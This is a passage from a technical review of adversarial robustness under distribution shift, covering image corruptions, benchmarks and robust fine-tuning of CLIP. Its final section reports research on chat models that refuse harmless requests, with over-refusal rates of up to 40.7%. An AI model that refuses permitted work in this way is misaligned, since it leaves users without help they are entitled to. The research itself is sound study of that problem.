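A related theorem shows that if a classifier, whatever its design, misclassifies a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A classifier therefore cannot withstand attacks on noisy images unless it makes very few errors in noise. As this suggests, adversarial training improved accuracy in noise on CIFAR-10.

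Ford and colleagues also propose noise as a check for gradient masking that needs little computation. They tested several published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had since broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Pang and colleagues found that hypersphere embedding had lower accuracy in noise on ImageNet, which by this standard is another reason to doubt its large gains under PGD. The check can be wrong, since the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstood small attacks better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

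These results are for Gaussian noise and do not hold for all corruptions. At the most severe reduction in contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 55.3% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

### Why noise and fog give opposite results

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, attribute the difference to spatial frequency. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across an image, like the brightness of an evening sky. High-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally, so it has far more high-frequency content. Fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low frequencies.

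Suppose the left four pixels in a row of eight have an average brightness of 0.2 and the right four 0.8. The values also alternate by ±0.03 from pixel to pixel, forming a fine texture like fur. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 0.03, can erase this texture but can only shrink the step between the two halves from 0.6 to 0.54, so adversarial training favours the step.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 swamps the alternation but typically moves the average of each half by only 0.05, so a network that relies on the step still works. If fog instead brightens the left half by 0.5, the step shrinks to 0.1 and the alternation stays intact. A network that relies on the step is then likely to make errors, but one that also uses the alternation still has a usable signal.

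To test the explanation, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed size that contained only some frequencies. At the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. At high frequencies, the adversarially trained network did far better. They also trained a network without attacks but with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies from each image before the network receives it. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities:

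| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 74.5% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 87.7% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 90.0% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 69.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 81.9% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 83.0% |

The filter alone produces the same pattern of gains and losses as adversarial training, which supports the explanation.

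Whether adversarial training helps overall can depend on the measure. It raised average accuracy by 3.7 points, but it also raised the mean corruption error, calculated here relative to the ordinary network's errors, by 8%. On brightened images, the error rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, a factor of about 2.6. On images with shot noise, the error fell from 32.3% to 17.3%, which is a much larger change in percentage points, but the error only roughly halved.

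However, frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog, and its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in an image.

Brightening an image is also a low-frequency change, yet the adversarially trained network was almost as accurate on brightened images as on clean ones. Unlike brightening, fog and reduced contrast shrink the differences between pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore small differences may miss features that an ordinary network still detects.

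### How the perturbation budget changes the result

Most early comparisons used published robust networks, whose developers had chosen perturbation budgets to resist attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, instead trained ResNet-18 networks with a range of budgets. With ℓ∞ attacks, average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% for ordinary training, 82.7% for adversarial training with a budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with the standard 8/255. Adversarial training could seem very useful or slightly harmful, depending on the budget. The 1/255 budget lowered clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%.

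Results for ℓ2 budgets show what happens to individual corruptions:

| Corruption | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
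| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

The average is best at a budget of 0.1, a fifth of the standard one. At larger budgets, the loss of clean accuracy also lowers accuracy on corrupted images. A smaller budget reduces the losses in fog and at reduced contrast, but they appear even at the smallest budget.

Normalising attacked images separately helps accuracy in fog. AdvProp, which does this, kept 88.2% accuracy on foggy images, almost the same as ordinary training, and had 94.7% accuracy on clean images. Its average accuracy on corrupted images was 82.9%, close to that of plain adversarial training with a small perturbation budget, because it gained less on noise.

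These gains extend to changes far larger than those used in training. The most severe fog moves an image by an average ℓ2 distance of 10.2 and the most severe brightening by 13.0, both at least a hundred times the best budget. At that budget, accuracy barely changed on brightened images but fell by 11 points on foggy ones. The size of a change is therefore a poor predictor of whether robust training will help with it.

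The benefit nearly disappeared on larger images. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, tuned ℓ2 training raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4%, and ℓ∞ training raised it to 47.7%. Yi and colleagues measured a much larger gain on ImageNet-C, but they compared against an unusually weak ordinary network. Kireev and colleagues chose the perturbation budgets that gave the best results on the test corruptions, which could make their method look better than it is, but choosing them on four other corruptions led to the same test accuracies.

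How the images are stored also affects ImageNet-C results. Ford and colleagues took a network trained with Gaussian noise and tested it on the most severe noise corruption. The network was 57% accurate when they applied the noise directly, but only 10% accurate on the published files, in which JPEG compression had added faint artefacts.

Someone who cares only about corruptions has better options than adversarial training. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image, reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C without adversarial training. Adding ℓ2 adversarial training with small perturbations raised this to 88.3%. AutoAugment, another set of image alterations, averaged 86% in tests by Yin and colleagues and, unlike adversarial training, improved accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images.

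### Natural shifts after correcting for clean accuracy

Results on natural shifts are less encouraging. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used methods meant to improve robustness. On ImageNetV2, the effective robustness of six adversarially trained networks ranged from −0.1 to +1.4 points. Ordinary networks varied by about a point in either direction, so adversarial training had close to no effect.

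Absolute accuracy was much lower. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 had 62.4% clean accuracy, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary one. Half a point of effective robustness recovers very little of that 13.7-point loss. Among models with robustness methods or additional training data, the correlation between resistance to PGD and effective robustness was −0.05 on ImageNetV2 and −0.26 on ObjectNet. The weak negative correlation on ObjectNet is at least consistent with the greater reliance on backgrounds that Moayeri and colleagues describe.

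Robust training looked better in tests on video. Each test takes a frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, and counts the network as correct only if it labels them all correctly. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other. But among ResNet-50 models, their accuracy on the worst frames was on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than that of ordinary networks. Robustness may transfer to this test because, as in an attack, the changes are small and the worst one counts.

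The largest gain was on the renditions in ImageNet-R. An adversarially trained network that also removes noise from its internal features had 22.7 points of effective robustness and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. Renditions often keep an object's shape but change its texture, so a network that relies less on fine detail could have an advantage.

This result comes from a single network, though, and Kireev and colleagues found no gain with small perturbation budgets. On the ImageNet-R images from their 100 classes, accuracy was 33.2% with ordinary training and with both kinds of adversarial training. They had chosen the budgets to suit corrupted images, and larger ones might have helped.

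ImageNet-A cannot settle this question. It contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and networks with lower clean accuracy than that ResNet-50, including the adversarially trained networks in the study, score close to chance on it. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several of the natural shifts, and it did not always help.

### Robust accuracy on shifted images

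A network can also lose its resistance to attack when the images change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured this in *OODRobustBench* for 706 models and 23 dataset shifts. The shifts were 15 corruptions, applied to both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and four natural shifts for each dataset. The team attacked the shifted images with MM5, which is about 32 times as fast as AutoAttack and gives similar results. They also tested six changes to the attack on the original images, including a larger budget, a different norm, recolouring and spatial distortion.

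| Training data and budget | Average loss of robust accuracy, shifted images | Average loss, changed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 points | 42 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 27 points | 22 points |

For CIFAR-10 networks with the ℓ∞ budget, robustness fell by an average of 30 points in fog and 32 at reduced contrast, but only 9 in Gaussian noise. The corruptions that most harm robust networks' clean predictions therefore also reduce their robustness most. However, networks trained with one method, HAT, lost 46 points in Gaussian noise.

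Some individual results show how clean and robust accuracy change. The "Shifted" columns average the natural shifts and the corruptions, weighting the two groups equally.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust, shifted images | Robust, changed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
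| AS, two combined networks | 95.2% | 79.0% | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Hypersphere embedding, WideResNet-34-20 | 85.1% | 66.9% | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| Standard adversarial training with early stopping, WideResNet-34-20 | 85.3% | 66.4% | 53.5% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Fast adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |

The network trained on synthetic images kept 82% of its clean accuracy under shift but only 63% of its robust accuracy. More robust networks lose more points of robust accuracy under shift, as Li and colleagues stress, but they keep about as large a proportion of it as less robust networks do. The least robust network in the table lost 18 points and kept 58%, whereas the most robust one lost 26 points and kept 63%.

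Robust accuracy on the original images usually predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones well. For most dataset shifts, a linear fit explains more than 90% of the variation between models. The fit is weaker for noise, fog, contrast, ImageNet-A and renditions of CIFAR-10's classes. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy does not predict robustness under shift, nor does robust accuracy predict accuracy on shifted images.

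If the line is extended to a network with perfect robust accuracy on the original images, the limit on shifted CIFAR-10 images is 66% for the ℓ∞ budget and 71% for the ℓ2 budget. The limit on shifted ImageNet images is 43%. The CIFAR-10 line rises by roughly 0.7 points per point of robust accuracy on the original images. At the 90% ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues predict for the ℓ∞ budget, it would give about 59% under shift. For fog on ImageNet, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on the original images yields only about one point under shift. These limits assume that the trend continues far beyond current networks, and a different training method could break it.

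### Methods that exceed the trend

Li and colleagues adapted effective robustness to attacks by measuring how far a network's robust accuracy under shift exceeds what this line predicts. The largest gains came when the attack changed, with 16.2 points for hypersphere embedding, 10.7 for a method called MMA and 9.4 for AS. Hypersphere embedding ranked 70th by robust accuracy on the original images but third on the combined ranking.

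The network with hypersphere embedding is about as robust on shifted images as the similar network with standard adversarial training, with robust accuracy of 32.4% compared with 32.0%. Its lead comes from the changed attacks, where it scored 46.2% compared with 27.8%. Some of these attacks follow the gradient of the network's loss, and the scale of hypersphere embedding's scores can mislead them, so part of the lead may be gradient masking.

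Gains on shifted images were much smaller. With a ResNet-18, VR, a defence against unfamiliar attacks, exceeded the trend by 1.7 points, compared with 0.2 for standard adversarial training. VR had slightly higher robust accuracy under shift than standard adversarial training (31.4% versus 30.2%) but much lower clean accuracy (72.9% versus 83.4%). Ibrahim and colleagues' combination of MSD and REx reached only 26.2% robust accuracy under shift. More training data, larger networks and newer architectures improved robust accuracy under shift, and vision transformers exceeded the trend by more than the other architectures compared.

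*OODRobustBench* concerns networks trained on one distribution, while *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) examines training on several source domains and testing on an unseen one. It covers empirical robustness, which comes from adversarial training and which researchers measure with attacks, and certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the prediction. The guarantees came from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, and from a related method for spatial deformations. Both kinds of robustness carried over to unseen domains, including in a medical task with a real shift. This is compatible with the large losses in *OODRobustBench*, because robustness can carry over in part.

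### Whether accuracy under shift protects against attacks

Training for shifted data does not by itself make a network robust to attack. Li and colleagues attacked two networks from the top of RobustBench's leaderboard for common corruptions. CARD-Deck had 96.5% clean and 83.5% shifted accuracy, but 1.0% robust accuracy. A network by Kireev and colleagues had 94.7% clean and 80.3% shifted accuracy, but 0.1% robust accuracy. It was trained with small adversarial perturbations, which evidently gave almost no protection against attacks at the standard budget of 8/255.

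The formula for linear classifiers helps explain this. If adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to an input fooled such a classifier only once in a million tries, the nearest error would still be at an ℓ2 distance of 0.48, just within the standard budget of 0.5. A benchmark that samples corruptions would almost never find that error, but an attacker would.

Both networks were built to handle corruptions, so they are only indirect evidence about methods that learn from several domains, such as invariant risk minimisation. But those methods are also designed for average accuracy on new data, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to remove errors that only a deliberate search would find.

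### Results by type of shift

The table compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on unattacked images. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy unless stated otherwise.

| Type of shift | Effect of robust training on shifted accuracy | Size of the effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Higher on CIFAR-10 | +7 to +38, depending on the noise and the budget | Strong on CIFAR-10, where several groups agree and theory supports the result for Gaussian noise |
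| Blur | Usually higher on CIFAR-10 | −5 to +25 | Fairly strong on CIFAR-10, but varies with the kind of blur |
| Fog and reduced contrast | Lower | −2 at the smallest ℓ2 budget to −34 at the largest | Strong on CIFAR-10, though the mechanism is only partly clear |
| All common corruptions, small budget | Higher on CIFAR-10, almost unchanged on ImageNet with 100 classes | About +8 to +9 on CIFAR-10 at the best budgets, up to +1 on ImageNet | Good on CIFAR-10, limited on larger images |
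| All common corruptions, standard ℓ∞ budget | Mixed | −1 to +4 on CIFAR-10 | Moderate, depends on the network and the measure |
| New photographs similar to the old ones (ImageNetV2) | Lower, in line with clean accuracy | Effective robustness of −0.1 to +1.4 | Good, from many models in one large study |
| Neighbouring video frames | Lower on average, but higher than clean accuracy predicts | −8.5 and −0.7, with effective robustness of +6.7 and +4.9 | Moderate, from two datasets in one study |
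| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | Higher in one network, unchanged with small budgets | +5.7 and 0 | Weak, from very few networks |
| New backgrounds | Larger loss for ℓ2 training, mixed for ℓ∞ | On ImageNet-9, an 18.9% loss instead of 9.7% at the largest ℓ2 budget | Moderate for ℓ2, weak for ℓ∞ |

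## Does robust fine-tuning of pretrained models cost accuracy on unseen tasks?

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained on a single labelled dataset. A model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images already has good accuracy on many datasets, so researchers can measure how much of that accuracy robust fine-tuning removes.

### How CLIP classifies images from new classes

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, each of which outputs a vector. OpenAI trained both on 400 million captioned images, so that an image's vector points in nearly the same direction as its caption's. To classify images, a user writes a short text t_k for each class, such as "a photo of a hatchback". CLIP picks the class whose text makes the smallest angle with the image:

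$$\hat y = \arg\max_k\; \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \psi(t_k)\big)$$

Hypersphere embedding also classifies by angle, but it learns each class's vector from labelled images. CLIP can recognise a new class from its name alone, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

Researchers usually make CLIP robust by fine-tuning it on ImageNet, then test it on datasets of cars, flowers, textures or satellite images. CLIP gets no labelled examples from these datasets, so its accuracy there depends on what it learned in pretraining. A drop in accuracy means that fine-tuning has damaged that knowledge. These datasets test generalisation more broadly than most of the shifts in earlier sections, because the classes change as well as the images. They are called "unseen" because fine-tuning did not use them, but the web images from pretraining probably included plenty of cars and flowers.

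### Training on labels or on the original features

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced a method now known as TeCoA. It keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder to give attacked ImageNet images the right label:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))/\tau}}$$

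Here z is the attacked version of image x, y is the correct class, and τ is a constant that controls how much small differences between cosines affect the probabilities. The method raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

This loss depends only on the angles between images and the texts for ImageNet's classes, so it does not penalise changes that affect only other classes. Suppose fine-tuning uses two classes, "car" with the vector (1, 0, 0) and "bird" with (0, 1, 0). An image of a hatchback has the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6). If fine-tuning changes this to (0.8, 0, −0.6), the cosines with "car" and "bird" stay at 0.8 and 0, so the loss does not change. Suppose also that the text vectors for "hatchback" and "saloon", which fine-tuning never used, are (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). The image's cosine with "hatchback" falls from 1 to 0.28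 and its cosine with "saloon" rises from 0.28 to 1, so CLIP now classifies the hatchback as a saloon.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE to prevent this. It uses no labels or texts. Instead, it keeps the features of an attacked image close to those that the original encoder φ₀ gives the unattacked image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

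In the example, the change from 0.6 to −0.6 would add 1.44 to this loss. FARE also preserves the length of the features, which has no effect on TeCoA's loss. Length matters for models such as LLaVA, which pass CLIP's image features to a language model without normalising them.

The group proved that small changes to the features leave every possible class text with nearly the same cosine:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2$$

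If an image's original features have length 10 and fine-tuning moves them by 0.5, the image's cosine similarity to each class changes by at most 0.1. A class that led by more than 0.2 therefore stays ahead, whether or not it appears in ImageNet.

### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, on ImageNet with both methods. They tested it on ImageNet and 13 unseen datasets, using two of AutoAttack's attacks with perturbations of up to 4/255.

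| Model and training budget | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked | Unseen, no attack | Unseen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

TeCoA lost clean accuracy on unseen datasets but not on ImageNet, so testing only on ImageNet would miss the loss. On ImageNet, it gained five points with the smaller budget, because the original CLIP had never trained on ImageNet's labels. On the unseen datasets, it lost 13 points with the smaller budget and 19 with the larger, at which accuracy on flowers and cars fell by about 40 points each. FARE lost 6 and 12 points on the unseen datasets. At the larger budget, it was as robust as TeCoA on those datasets, though less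 robust on ImageNet.

Some of TeCoA's drop in accuracy may come from fine-tuning on ImageNet rather than from the attacks, since ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce CLIP's accuracy on other datasets. This doesn't explain FARE's drops of 6 and 12 points, because with an attack budget of zero, the original encoder would already have a training loss of zero and fine-tuning would not change it. FARE's drops are therefore a fairly direct measure of how much accuracy this method loses by making the model robust.

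The same pattern appears when the encoders are part of LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues found that its average score across two captioning and two question-answering datasets was 76.2 with the original encoder, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA. FARE and TeCoA were both trained at 4/255.

### Choosing which changes to penalise

FARE penalises a change in the features equally in every direction, although some directions matter more for telling classes apart. Other methods instead match the original model's predictions, but this protects only the directions that separate the texts used in training. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, use the text encoder to choose the directions. Their method, TRAG, works as follows:

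1. For each ImageNet class name, calculate how small changes to the text encoder's input would move the text vector.
2. Give more weight to the directions in which the vector moves most.
3. For each image, combine these weights, counting the class names that the original CLIP finds most similar to the image most heavily.
4. Fine-tune on attacked images with the TeCoA loss plus a penalty on changes in the weighted directions.

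With Δr for the change in an image's normalised features and M_x for the matrix of weights, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \lambda\,\Delta r^{\top} M_x\,\Delta r$$

If the weights for two directions are 1.5 and 0.5, a change of 0.2 in the first direction adds 0.06 to the penalty, and the same change in the second adds 0.02. FARE would penalise both changes equally.

Cui and colleagues compared the methods on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, with a perturbation budget of 2/255 for training and testing. They too used two of AutoAttack's attacks. The averages below cover the 15 unseen datasets and leave out ImageNet, which the published averages include.

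| Method | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked | Unseen, no attack | Unseen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9% | 0.3% | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 55.7% | 23.3% | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| FARE | 56.9% | 23.8% | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| TRAG | 71.2% | 41.5% | 58.8% | 34.7% |

The accuracy loss on unseen datasets has shrunk from 17 points with TeCoA to 9 with FARE and 7 with TRAG, while robust accuracy has risen. Less than half of TRAG's advantage over FARE comes from its choice of which directions to penalise. A model trained the same way, but with all directions penalised equally, averaged only 0.9 points lower than TRAG across all 16 datasets without an attack and 0.7 points lower with one.

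The remaining loss varies by dataset. TRAG kept nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and slightly improved it on sketches of ImageNet's classes, but lost about 21 points on food photographs and satellite images. The loss also grows with the perturbation budget. Averaged over all 16 datasets, TRAG's accuracy was 1.9 points below the original CLIP's at a budget of 1/255 and 11.1 points below at 4/255, while FARE's was 3.7 and 17.9 points below.

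In these tests, FARE moved the normalised features of unattacked images by about 0.4, enough to change a cosine similarity by up to 0.4. Schlarmann and colleagues' theorem explains why preserving features should help, but it guarantees few individual predictions when features move this far.

### Fine-tuning on web images instead of ImageNet

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, replaced ImageNet with a million captioned images from the web. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP to match attacked images with their captions, much as in its original pretraining. The full version also penalises changes to features and predictions. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, it had 55.8% accuracy on clean images from 14 unseen datasets and 37.7% under AutoAttack. TeCoA had 51.4% and 32.2%, and the original CLIP had 62.0% and almost zero.

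FARE was more accurate without an attack, at 59.5%, but its robust accuracy was only 21.0%. This FARE baseline looks weak, because Cui and colleagues found FARE and TeCoA about equally robust at this budget. When they trained the methods on the same set of captioned web images, FARE beat AdvFLYP with and without an attack.

Xing and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning on web images better preserves accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet. They compared AdvFLYP, which uses web images, with PMG-AFT, which fine-tunes on ImageNet and also trains the model to match the original CLIP's predictions. The last column averages results on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

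| Model | ImageNet, no attack | Four shifted versions, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.8% | 41.9% |
| PMG-AFT, trained on ImageNet | 61.7% | 32.7% |
| AdvFLYP, trained on web images | 52.4% | 33.3% |

PMG-AFT gained two points of accuracy on ImageNet but lost nine on the shifted versions, so its effective robustness fell sharply. Training on web images hardly reduced this drop. Both methods lost about a third of CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet. This is consistent with Moayeri and colleagues' view that robust networks rely more on backgrounds, though ObjectNet changes more than the background.

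Another method in the study, TGA-ZSR, had 37.9% accuracy on the unseen datasets under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack. Cui and colleagues measured 29.3% for their version of TGA-ZSR, using two of AutoAttack's attacks and twice the perturbation budget, so the near-zero accuracy may be specific to one implementation. Either way, PGD results alone are as unreliable for these models as for smaller classifiers.

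### Adversarial pretraining from scratch

Fine-tuning with FARE took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, suspected that such brief training on ImageNet causes overfitting, and trained a model called ΔCLIP on attacked images from the start. They first trained a text encoder on clean data and froze it. They then trained the image encoder on DataComp-1B, a collection of web images, in three stages with increasing image sizes and numbers of attack steps. The encoder was trained on more than five billion images in total, counting repeats. The attack budget was 4/255 for the first two stages and 8/255 for the last.

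The table averages their results over five shifted versions of ImageNet and nine other datasets. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then under two of AutoAttack's attacks at 4/255. The group did not attack OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on public data.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted versions of ImageNet | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.6% / 0% | 74.0% / 0% | 72.7% / 0% |
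| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 72.8% / – | 63.3% / – | 73.4% / – |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9% / 42.5% | 50.4% / 24.6% | 47.8% / 23.3% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8% / 35.4% | 53.3% / 21.4% | 56.6% / 23.8% |
| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 74.8% / 60.0% | 67.1% / 50.6% | 73.0% / 56.3% |

On the nine other datasets, ΔCLIP matches the accuracy of the ordinary models and is more than twice as robust as the fine-tuned ones. Satellite images are again an exception: ΔCLIP's accuracy on them is 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for the original CLIP. On the shifted versions of ImageNet, its accuracy falls between those of the two ordinary models.

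But the comparison favours ΔCLIP, whose image encoder is about twice as large as those of the ordinary models. It was also trained on different images, half of which had captions written by another AI model. An ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B reaches about 79% on ImageNet, four points more than the larger ΔCLIP. Robust pretraining probably still reduces accuracy somewhat, but there is no matched baseline to show how much, as is also the case for many smaller classifiers.

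When Wang and colleagues used ΔCLIP in LLaVA, accuracy on questions about images fell only from 76.6% to 75.9%. When they then also trained all of LLaVA on attacked images, accuracy without an attack fell to 74.1% with a budget of 4/255 and to 69.4% with 8/255.

### Changing only a few parameters

Another way to preserve a pretrained model's abilities is to leave most of the model unchanged. The usual technique, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines LoRA with adversarial training and reports better robustness on eight datasets with "minimal impact on clean accuracy". But the model receives a few labelled examples of the task, so these results don't measure accuracy on unseen tasks. The robustness results are also for PGD and a one-step attack, both weaker than AutoAttack.

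Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that about 5% of a network's parameters received two thirds of the total gradient during adversarial training. Their method, SAFT, updates only those parameters. A ViT-B image classifier fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with SAFT was more robust under all four attacks than one with every parameter trained. It was also 3.0 points more accurate on clean images and 2.8 points more accurate under PGD than one fine-tuned with LoRA.

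These results are for the dataset that the network was fine-tuned on, so they do not show whether SAFT preserves accuracy on unseen tasks. Freezing 95% of the parameters does not guarantee this, because the other 5% can have a large effect on accuracy. When the group set the corresponding 5% to zero in a fully trained robust network, clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 29.8%. Setting a random 5% to zero lowered it only to 81.8%.

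### Changing the training data of language models

Text has no direct equivalent of a small change in pixel values, so researchers usually test the robustness of language models by swapping characters or replacing words. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (*Generalized but not Robust?*, 2022) examined how four methods designed for shifted data affect this robustness. Two of them, adding datasets and augmentation, enlarge the training set. Debiasing trains the model to rely less on misleading patterns, and filtering removes the 90% of examples that are easiest to get right from such patterns alone.

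The tests covered language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), question answering and handwritten digits. For the two language tasks, each cell gives accuracy on the original test data, on data from other sources, and on altered versions of the original text. The cells for digits give only the first two.

| Training | Language inference | Question answering | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
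| Original data | 89.6 / 61.7 / 79.7 | 63.8 / 32.9 / 59.5 | 98.4 / 46.0 |
| Extra datasets | 87.8 / 63.3 / 80.0 | 65.1 / 42.7 / 61.0 | 98.5 / 47.4 |
| Augmentation | 87.2 / 63.1 / 80.0 | 63.8 / 32.4 / 60.5 | 99.3 / 53.2 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 / 63.4 / 80.1 | 64.6 / 34.3 / 60.6 | 98.9 / 68.7 |
| Filtering | 62.6 / 65.8 / 64.3 | 49.6 / 21.4 / 47.4 | 95.3 / 33.7 |

The first three methods usually improved accuracy on other sources and slightly improved it on altered text, so the two goals did not conflict here. Filtering gave the best accuracy on other sources in language inference, but the worst in the other two tasks. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that it also seriously harms robustness.

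That conclusion needs a qualification, because filtering made the models less accurate in general rather than more sensitive to changes in wording. In language inference, the filtered model did no worse on altered text than on the original. In question answering, its score fell by 2.2 points when the text was altered, compared with 4.2 for the model trained on all the data. These alterations were fixed in advance, but a separate test used an attack that searched for changes that fooled each model. The attack needed only slightly fewer tries against the filtered models.

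In digit classification, accuracy on data from other sources and robustness to attack both rose as the training set grew. This does not show that one causes the other, since more data can improve both.

### Chat models and harmless requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests even when users try to get around this. The training can make a model less capable in general, or make it refuse harmless requests that look dangerous.

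*AdvChain*, a method for models that reason step by step before answering, is adversarial in a looser sense than PGD training. Its training examples include reasoning that hesitates unnecessarily over a request and then corrects itself. *AdvChain* (2025) reports these scores before and after training:

| Model | Math-500 | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 92.8 → 93.4 | 51.3 → 49.3 | 37.6 → 36.5 |
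| Qwen3-4B | 97.0 → 96.2 | 71.4 → 69.5 | 53.0 → 52.4 |

Five of the six scores fell, but none by more than two points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its two-point drops each equal less than one problem. The trained models also refused far fewer harmless requests than models with conventional safety training, but that comparison does not show whether the method increases refusals relative to the original model.

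*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 existing language models rather than testing a training method. It found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often models complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. If safety required more refusals in general, the models that complied with fewer harmful requests should have refused more harmless ones. The models refused between 0.3% and 40.7% of harmless requests, and several complied with almost no harmful ones. Llama-3-8B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests and refused 11.1% of harmless ones.

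With 21 models, the true correlation could be as large as about 0.4 in either direction. The models also differ in size, training data and safety methods, which could hide a trade-off within each model. A developer who makes a given model more cautious may still find that it refuses more harmless requests. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare versions of the same model with different amounts of adversarial training.
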